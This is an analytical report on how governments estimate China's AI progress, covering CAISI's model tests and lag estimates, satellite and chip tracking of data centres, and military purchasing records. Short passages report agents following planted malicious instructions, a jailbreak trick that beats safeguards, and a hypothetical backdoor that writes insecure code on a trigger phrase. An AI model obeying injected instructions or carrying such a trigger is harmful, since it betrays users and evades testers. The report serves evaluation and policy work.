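Real analysts don't know the rates assumed in this example, because they have no record of past leaps. They could estimate how often an indicator gives a false alarm by applying it to American developers, using only what an outsider can see, and then asking the companies what was happening. The companies would have to share more about their internal research than US law currently requires.

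## How much does testing a rival's released models reveal?

A government that can run a rival's released model doesn't have to rely on the developer's claims. In the United States, CAISI tests such models and published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Its tests of Chinese models up to summer 2026 carry the old name.

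### How CAISI runs a test

When a Chinese developer releases an open-weight model, CAISI's testers start by downloading it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how they took the model's parameters from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran them on their own cloud servers. They sent no questions to Z.ai, the Beijing company that released GLM-5.2 in June. A company's own service can give different results, especially in tests of safeguards. Running a separate copy also keeps the developer from seeing the questions.

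The testers then set the model up as its developer recommends. Z.ai seemed to be serving its customers a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, so the testers used that version too. Even small choices can affect the results, as GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without the prompt Z.ai supplied for mathematics problems.

The testers check their set-up for mistakes by trying to reproduce a score the developer has already published. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro that April, it reran GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and got the result DeepSeek had reported. A much lower score would have suggested a mistake in CAISI's set-up.

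CAISI commits to its benchmarks in advance, so its testers can't drop the ones on which a Chinese model does well. Some of the benchmarks aren't public. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote, the model rewrites a program in another language, and hidden checks measure how much of the new version works. ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, has a "semi-private" section that only a few outside organisations may have seen. Developers can't easily train a model on questions they haven't seen, so a good score on these tests is stronger evidence of general skill.

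The last step is to limit how much work each model may do, since a model that can keep trying will usually solve more. CAISI gives every model the same software for multi-step tasks and the same token budget. Each token a model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every token it reads, whether new or reread, adds another 0.02. A model that wrote 500,000 tokens and read two million, half of them new, would use 770,000 of its budget. The limit was one million for PortBench and for a set of hacking challenges, and 500,000 for a set of software repairs.

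CAISI's testers access American models through the companies' cloud services. For the capability tests in July 2026, they used versions of GPT-5.5 and of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview that lacked the outer safeguards applied to ordinary customers. This is a sensible way to compare what each country's models can do at their best, but a member of the public would get less help with hacking from GPT-5.5 than its score suggests.

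### From test scores to a lag in months

CAISI combines the results with a version of item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for marking exams. Each model gets an ability score, θ, and each task gets a difficulty score, δ. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

This is the logistic function. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%, and it approaches 100% as ability exceeds difficulty by a wider margin. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. In May 2026, those results came from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) so that a field with many benchmarks would not dominate.

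CAISI's scores are easiest to read as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Every 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving any given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference of 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times as good. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, a success rate of about 93%. In July CAISI described the scale as a tenfold rise in odds for every 400 points, which makes the ratio about 14 but leaves the success rate at about 93%.

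The same 460-point gap looks much smaller on easy tasks. If V4 Pro solves a task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it 99% of the time, a difference of 9 percentage points. If V4 Pro solves a task only 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it 58% of the time, a difference of 48 percentage points. A developer can therefore make its model look close to the frontier by reporting mostly easy benchmarks. CAISI found that both models scored 96% on one set of advanced school mathematics problems. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%.

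CAISI's testers estimate the lag between countries by plotting each country's best models by release date, fitting a trend line for each country and measuring the time between the lines. In May 2026 the lag was about eight months. They also found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old.

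Random error is too small to explain that disagreement. The best American score had risen from GPT-5's level, roughly 800, to 1,260 in about eight months, or nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro, 28 points either way, equals about two weeks of progress, while the choice of benchmarks changed the estimate by six months.

### The evaluations since 2025

| Published | Chinese models | Design | Capability result |
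|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks, including security and censorship, against four American models | Best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 8 capability benchmarks, against three American and three DeepSeek models | Modest gain on V3.1, but below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on software and hacking |
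| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 benchmarks in five fields | Level with GPT-5, about 8 months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 9 capability benchmarks in four fields, plus security and safeguards | Level with GPT-5.2 overall (about 6 months) and with Opus 4.6 in hacking (about 4 months) |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (joint test with UK AISI) | 41 exploit-writing tasks and 10 attempts at a simulated network attack | Above GLM-5.2, well below the best American models |

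NIST's 2025 evaluation tested security as well as capability. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that software agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. These results help Americans decide whether to use a Chinese model, but they are weak evidence of how far Chinese AI has advanced. They also went out of date. In July 2026, none of 31 publicly known attacks of this kind took control of the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

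CAISI took Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking as a sign that several Chinese companies could now build models at their country's frontier. The model's gains were uneven. It scored 50.5% on one hacking benchmark, compared with 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1, but on another both models scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. It slightly outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics test.

CAISI changed its tests between May and July, which may account for much of the apparent fall in China's lag from eight months to six. The 15 benchmarks used for the July figure included no test of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 percentage points. On most of the tests given to both GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 scored only a point or two higher, and on PortBench it scored two points lower.

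The most recent of the five evaluations was also the fastest. UK AISI and CAISI published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model. CAISI had needed about three weeks for GLM-5.2 and five for Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot had not yet released K3's parameters for download, and the two institutes ran only selected tests because of how the model was hosted. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot released the parameters later.

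The institutes first tested whether K3 could turn each of 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the best American models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step route through it that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 finished the route in one of its ten attempts, so it can attack a small, badly defended network without help once someone has let it in. But the network had no defenders, and K3 faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

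### Why estimates of the lag differ

Other estimates of China's lag are shorter or use different units. In September 2026 Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind the frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The same article reports that Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed in performance by a record-low 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The Korea Times cited a report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI as among those that found China appeared to be erasing the American lead.

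Some of these figures compare different things. Mozilla looked at open-weight models, whether or not they were Chinese. A percentage gap can't be converted into months, because its size depends on how hard the tests are. For example, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 were 6 points apart on graduate science questions and 34 points apart on PortBench.

The tests also change. In October 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Artificial Analysis then revised the index, and by late November Tom's Hardware gave the model's score as 47, against 65 for the new leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The revision probably lowered other models' scores too, so these figures don't show how much of the wider gap came from American progress.

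The gap also depends on when an analyst measures it. It is smallest just after a Chinese release and grows again with the next American one, as it did after Kimi K3. An analyst who measured only on Chinese launch days would consistently underestimate the lag.

On a narrow task the ranking can reverse. The Israeli security company A Security tested seven models on specially built websites with hidden flaws, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported the results in November 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, more than any of the five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. It cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 for the cheapest American model. These results don't contradict the joint test of K3. A Security's system gave each model a list of 100 leads to investigate, which is easier than building an attack on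 a browser from scratch. The company also used commercial versions of the American models, whose safeguards may have held them back, and it tested nothing from Anthropic.

The best-supported estimate of the lag in general capability in mid-2026 is six to eight months, because CAISI and Epoch AI reached that range separately. The lag may since have grown. Tom's Hardware suggests that it could reach nine months as the United States closes loopholes in chip rental and American companies get better at blocking distillation, but this is a projection rather than a measured result.

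A more exact figure might not change many decisions. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could slow its own AI development. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that evaluations have consistently put China months behind, yet Americans still believe it is about to catch up. Some of them suspect that benchmarks miss a hidden Chinese advantage, and another benchmark can't easily dispel that suspicion because benchmarks do miss things.

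### Objections to CAISI's methods

Outsiders can't check CAISI's private tests. CAISI has described PortBench only briefly, though it says it will publish more, and DeepSeek has no way to show that the test is unfair. CAISI also belongs to a government that wants American companies to win. When CAISI released the 2025 evaluation, Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

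CAISI says it uses private tests because models can't have seen the answers. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds benchmarks with CAISI, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test rather than the skill. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked them because V4 Pro failed them. That answers part of the complaint about bias, but CAISI could still have favoured kinds of task at which American models were already known to be strong.

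CAISI's figures show that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was worse than GPT-5.5 at the tasks in PortBench, but they don't show that DeepSeek cheated by training on public tests. V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, and only 44% on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, dropped just as far, from 73% to 41%, so PortBench is probably harder for any model of middling ability.

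The cost comparison is easier to criticise. To choose an American model to compare with V4 Pro, CAISI removed those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI reasoned that a fair comparison needs models of similar ability, and the two got similar overall scores, 749 and 800. But removing the expensive models meant that it compared V4 Pro with its cheapest serious competitor, not with the models that many customers were paying for. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much someone might save by switching from GPT-5.5.

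CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, and it left out two of its nine benchmarks: PortBench, because the cost method can't yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2, because of a technical fault. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the remaining seven, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. In 2025, by contrast, CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. CAISI probably wouldn't have published the later result if its only aim were to flatter American companies.

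### From lag to warning time

A lag matters partly because it lets a government estimate when a threat will arrive. In August 2026 IFP made such an estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose skill at hacking had led the US government to restrict its use. Because Chinese models had historically trailed by about eight months, IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy an equally capable model widely by the end of 2026. That left roughly four months to repair vulnerable software.

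The warning time could be shorter, because a developer can use a model before releasing it. If a Chinese company finished a model equal to Mythos in October and released it in December, the United States would have had two months of warning from the date of IFP's report instead of four, and no warning if officials had waited to see the released model.

An average lag also predicts poorly when the leader makes a sudden jump, because a rival improving at its usual pace will take longer than usual to catch up. IFP itself called Mythos a significant jump in hacking ability. CAISI's July figures put Chinese hacking ability only about four months behind, and the same arithmetic would have predicted a rival to Mythos by August. Kimi K3, which appeared in mid-July, was nowhere near that level on the joint tests.

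By late November 2026, IFP's forecast was still unresolved. Chinese models had become much better at hacking since the summer. In Moonshot's test on recently discovered flaws in widely used software, including the core of the Linux operating system, K3.1 Pro solved 90.5% of the tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 85.7% and the original K3 33.3%, according to kv.by. Moonshot was testing its own model, however, and its percentages are consistent with a test of just 21 tasks. Tom's Hardware judged that recent Chinese releases were falling short of expectations, particularly in cybersecurity. Neither Moonshot's result nor A Security's shows that a Chinese model had caught up with Mythos. To settle that question, CAISI or UK AISI would need to run the newest Chinese models and Mythos on the same tasks.

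### What testers can't see

Even a thorough test of a released model gives only a lower bound on the rival's capabilities, because users may find better prompts or train the model further for a particular job. Users who run an open-weight model themselves can also remove its safeguards, so CAISI treats its results on safeguards as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

Some of the tests are now too easy to measure progress. In July, all five models in CAISI's comparison scored at least 95% on all three mathematics benchmarks, so a large improvement in mathematics would barely have raised their scores. CAISI's published benchmarks also leave out some skills entirely, such as planning a military operation or analysing intelligence.

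Testers may also miss behaviour that appears only in certain conditions. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". A developer could, for example, train a model to write insecure code whenever a particular phrase appears in a request. Testers who never typed the phrase would see nothing wrong, and having the model's parameters wouldn't help much, because nobody can reliably read such a rule from billions of numbers. Even the language of a test can affect the result. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking went along with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when testers asked in Chinese but only 7% in English, so anyone who tested it only in English would have called it fairly uncensored.

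The largest gap concerns models that are never released for download. Moonshot said in October that it would release K3.1 Pro's parameters on 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). But it prepared a separate version for release, which left out the cybersecurity material it had used to train the original. On Moonshot's own test, that version solved 81% of the hacking tasks, compared with 90.5% for the original. A tester who downloaded it would therefore have underestimated the capabilities the company already had.

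Chinese developers may stop releasing their best models in this form. Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only through its online service, according to Tom's Hardware. CAISI could still test a model like that, but it would have to send its questions to Alibaba's servers, where the company could read them and adjust the answers. If Alibaba kept a model entirely for its own use, CAISI couldn't test it.

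## How can chips and data centres be tracked from outside?

Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that chips and data centres are the only input to AI research with much of a physical footprint. The other main inputs, data and algorithms, are much easier to hide. A company that keeps its best model private still can't easily hide the machines that trained it, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, and the buildings that house them need cooling equipment and power lines that satellites can photograph.

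Few companies can make AI chips, so governments can count the chips as they leave the factory as well as look for them where they run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes this narrow supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on.

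### Reading a data centre from above

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, which tracks 96 AI data centres, mostly in the United States. In December 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

Epoch's researchers usually begin with a company announcement or news report, then search satellite images of the area. They look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a factory. Chinese substations are often indoors, but the cables coming out of the building are still visible. A large building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Free, low-resolution images are enough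 to show builders clearing land, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

The fans matter because the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove. Epoch's researchers used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, size and fans. They then make two calculations:

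IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other sources of heat

Number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the servers and network

One group of analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated its capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow through the towers, listed in a permit, converts to about 212 MW. Most of the group's estimates are less exact. They expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, but an estimate can be far off if they misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

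Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, China, where builders began clearing land in October 2023. Two of the campus's three zones later got enough cooling for AI. Epoch judged that the first building was running by June 2025 because images showed coloured streaks on some of its fans, a sign that the blades were turning. In March 2026 water vapour rose above that building's towers, but a crane still stood over the second building. By May the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked in front. A third building was running by August, bringing the campus to 170 MW.

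Epoch converts power into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed. The table compares three Chinese sites with Colossus 2, one of the largest American ones.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW | Likely chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 81,000 | about 480 | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C |
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 221 MW | 123,000 | about 560 | Huawei Ascend 910C |
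| Zhangbei, Hebei | 169 MW | 32,000 | about 190 | Nvidia H20 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | about 1,180 | Nvidia |

The Horinger and Zhangbei data centres use almost the same amount of power, but Horinger has about two and a half times as much compute. Satellite images can't show this difference because it depends on which chips are inside. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* assumes that Alibaba installed Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. If Zhangbei held Ascend 910Cs at the same density as Ulanqab, the same images would imply about 94,000 H100-equivalents instead of 32,000.

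Images also often fail to show who uses a site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a possible owner and user of the chips, but labels this as speculation. FAS reports that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that such gaps limit the value of satellite images for tracking compute. FAS agrees that satellites can't see chips, but found that images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee contradicted some company announcements about those sites.

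### Heat, electricity and paperwork

Infrared sensors can show whether a finished data centre is running. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a large data centre in Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. SatVu sells such images, so it has an interest in praising them. The data centre belonged to a bitcoin miner, and bitcoin mining gives off heat just as AI does, so heat alone doesn't show which of the two a data centre is used for.

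Electricity records don't reliably identify AI data centres. These centres draw a steady load day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, but so do bitcoin mines and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency sites, some as large as 500 MW. Analysts would also need the local utility's records, which a rival government is unlikely to hand over.

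Construction documents can reveal a site before anything is visible from space. American data centres usually need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications may include blueprints and the owner's name. Chinese authorities also publish some records. Epoch learned from a local government notice in September 2026 that another Horinger building was nearly ready. Bloomberg found that officials in Xinjiang and Qinghai had authorised data centres meant to use restricted American chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The plans called for more than 115,000 of these chips across 39 sites, mostly in those two regions. However, an approval doesn't show that a company has found a way to buy the chips it hopes to install.

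Large data centres also leave financial traces. Epoch assumes that each gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, two-thirds of it for servers and networks. At that rate, a company that reported spending $10 billion on AI data centres could have built roughly 260 MW. Chinese prices may differ, so this is only a rough check on the images. Scher suggests that financial intelligence could also detect companies renting chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) also proposes looking for implausible explanations, such as a big AI company claiming to have used $1 billion of compute for weather simulations, and checking the records of suppliers of other specialised data-centre parts.

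### Counting chips

Analysts can also start from the number of chips made and try to account for each one. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of the owners in this last group, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

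Customs data can show which countries the chips went to. Epoch AI combines this data with production figures in a database described in its *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers avoid declaring their cargo, so analysts have to infer smuggling from discrepancies. For example, a trading company in a third country might buy thousands of chips but have no data centre to put them in.

Chips made in China are harder to count because American officials can't ask the manufacturer. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the number at 805,000, four times as many and up from 507,000 in 2024.

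The two figures may measure different things. Kessler described what Huawei could produce, while SemiAnalysis counted units shipped, which could include chips assembled from stockpiled parts. Outsiders can't resolve the difference without Huawei's records. But an official who treated 200,000 as a firm upper limit risked the mistake that analysts made with Soviet uranium ore in 1947. SemiAnalysis also warned that output could rise quickly. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, was using only a small part of its capacity for Ascends because phone processors were more profitable.

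Either number is small beside Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations judged in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold, it would not reach half of Nvidia's by 2027. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion by looking at memory. It expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two implies that Huawei would produce roughly 1% as much compute as Nvidia. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would have eleven times as much in total and still reach only about 11%.

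These estimates suggest that analysts should watch Chinese memory factories at least as closely as the plants that make processors. They also show that China's supply of compute depends heavily on American policy. CFR calculated that if the United States sold China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more compute than its own factories could produce in a single year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. American officials can count licensed sales from export records.

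Even an accurate count may overstate what Chinese developers can do with their chips. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

### From chips to a training run

Once analysts have a chip count, they can estimate how large a model those chips could train:

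training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and the developer runs them at 35% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The training run would then use about 2.7 × 10^26 operations.

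Suppose the chip count could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and utilisation could be anywhere from 25% to 45%. With 50,000 chips at 25%, the total falls to about 1 × 10^26. With 200,000 chips at 45%, it rises to about 7 × 10^26. The highest estimate is roughly seven times the lowest, even if the analyst knows how long the training lasted. If the run could have taken anywhere from 60 to 120 days, the range would be about fourteenfold.

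A sevenfold range is too wide to measure a capability lag of several months. Barnett cites rates of efficiency improvement between 3 and 60 times a year. At those rates, developers cut the compute needed for a given capability sevenfold in 6 to 22 months. A developer with better methods could therefore match a rival's model using much less compute. The calculation also assumes that every chip at the site worked on a single model, but some may have been used to answer customers' questions or run small experiments.

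The calculation is more useful for setting limits on what a site can train. On the same assumptions, all of Horinger's chips together could perform about 2.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, and Colossus 2 could match that in about a week. An analyst could reasonably conclude that Huawei can't train at Colossus 2's scale on that campus, however good its engineers are.

A low limit doesn't rule out an impressive model, though. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. On the assumptions above, about 1,500 chips could do that in 90 days. They would need roughly 1.5 MW, less than 1% of Horinger's power.

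### Finding data centres that nobody has declared

Researchers have studied hidden data centres mainly because a future treaty on AI would need a way to detect cheating. Their results also apply to peacetime monitoring, since a rival has no duty to declare anything. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how the outward signs of a data centre weaken as it gets smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | Can satellites find it, if nobody is hiding it? |
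|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building that size | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | No |

The 10 MW threshold comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample but none of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than one public project.

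They are less confident about detecting data centres that a government deliberately conceals. They conclude that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could fully rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000. That range is troubling because R1 would have needed far fewer.

A hidden data centre may be easiest to find while it is being built. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Building it would be technically feasible but conspicuous, since few factories make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. Once in place, the cluster would be much harder to find. The paper considers a data centre disguised as an ordinary industrial building more practical for a treaty violator, because deliveries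 and staff would attract little attention. Such a building might be easier to find than the underwater cluster once finished, but its construction would be less conspicuous.

Advances in distributed training also let developers split a training run across several data centres, so a rival might train a large model on clusters that are each too small to stand out. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) recommends concentrating on chips and their supply chain rather than on detecting secret data centres. Baker and colleagues agree that dispersed training makes searching for buildings less effective, but they think whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip would still work.

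That advice suits a treaty better than it suits unilateral monitoring of China. The United States can get information from Nvidia, and from allied governments about companies in their countries, but it has no such access to SMIC or to China's memory makers. As China makes more of its own chips, American analysts will see less of the supply chain and have to rely more on finding the buildings.

Chinese developers also rent chips abroad. A satellite can photograph a data centre in Malaysia, where Epoch lists a 473 MW site, but it can't show whose model is running there. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for rules requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are, because without such information the government can't know how China is using compute. Military sites are harder to find, because public researchers locate most data centres through company announcements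 and local records, and armed forces have little reason to publish either.

Small research clusters may be impossible to find. Scher cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less compute than eight H100s provide. He knows of no method that could reliably detect clusters that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a developer would still need a more visible cluster to test them properly.

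### Tracking compute like fissile material

The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that American intelligence agencies make it a priority to develop "unilateral means of AI compute monitoring", so that they know where foreign competitors have large amounts of compute and how they are using it. The agencies would combine satellite and infrared images with intercepted communications, human sources and an accounting of the chip supply. IFP argues that technology for checking declared data centres can only support an agreement if each side is confident that the other has no large undeclared ones. It adds that Washington may want a deal with a rival before that technology is ready, in which case the agencies would probably have to do much of the work of judging whether the rival was complying.

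IFP compares this to the way American agencies track fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons, to support International Atomic Energy Agency investigations. The comparison works in some respects. Advanced chips, like fissile material, are necessary for the finished product and hard to make, and only a few plants can produce them. In both cases, analysts can compare the amount produced with the amount they can locate, and investigate the difference.

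Chips are harder to track, however. Companies sell them by the million for ordinary business, and a developer can rent them in another country without moving anything across a border. The number of chips needed for a given AI capability also falls every year, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is limited by physics and changes slowly. A cluster too small to matter in 2026 might matter in 2028, so analysts would have to keep lowering their threshold and searching for smaller sites.

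IFP also asks the agencies to find out how rivals are using their compute, which is harder than locating it. Spinning fans and a warm roof show that a data centre is busy, but analysts would need an intercepted message or a source inside the company to learn what the company is training there.

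## How do governments learn about work that is never published?

To find out about a rival's internal models, methods and military use of AI, governments search public records, use spies, and draw on what their own AI companies notice about foreign developers.

| Source | Internal models | Methods | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public records | Very little | Ideas that researchers publish or patent | Who is buying what, but rarely how they use it |
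| Secret collection | Could reveal test results and release plans | Could reveal unpublished techniques | Could reveal purpose and plans |
| Domestic AI companies | Indirect signs, such as the help a rival's engineers ask for | Which skills a rival copies from American models | Occasional misuse of American models |

The entries for secret collection describe what it could reveal. How much American agencies have actually collected is classified.

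### What military purchasing records show

Chinese military units often publish notices when they want to buy software, and sometimes name the winning bidder. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for Recorded Future, combines these notices with military newspapers, academic papers, patent applications and contractors' websites to investigate AI in Chinese military intelligence.

By late May 2025, Haver had found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in purchasing documents from the military and the defence industry. These came from fewer than 150 documents, because Haver's searches counted some of them more than once. The earliest document dated from February, the month after DeepSeek released R1, and most came from the next three months. DeepSeek appeared much more often than other Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen.

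The records gave much less evidence of what the military was doing with AI. Among hundreds of likely references to generative AI, which produces text, images or code, Haver identified three likely attempts to acquire it for intelligence work and another fifteen plausible ones. One was a November 2024 tender for a system that would scan the internet for early signs of infectious disease. A month later, Zhongke Wenge, a Beijing company, placed first in the bidding. An analyst can learn from these documents what the buyer wanted and who probably won the contract, but not whether the system worked.

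Haver inferred from a company filing that the military was probably using DeepSeek for intelligence, which none of the purchasing records showed. TRS, a Chinese software contractor, wrote in its annual report that two military universities were among the customers for its intelligence model, which it had built on DeepSeek's technology. TRS has an incentive to exaggerate, and Haver did not check contractors' technical claims. According to the filing, TRS first used a DeepSeek model in April 2024, nine months before R1 surprised Washington. But TRS did not publish the filing until April 2025, too late for it to serve as a warning.

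Later research found that the Chinese military was still adopting DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) reported that Chinese military experts wanted to build it into every stage of command, from surveillance to communications. Reuters reviewed purchasing notices and patents itself but could not verify all the tenders Cheung and Lau had seen (*DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs*).

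A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations (Taipei Times, 2025). Purchasing records, such as a tender that mentions DeepSeek, can't establish that the company was willing, because its main models are open-weight and a contractor can download one and install it in a military system without asking. The State Department may have had secret evidence of direct help.

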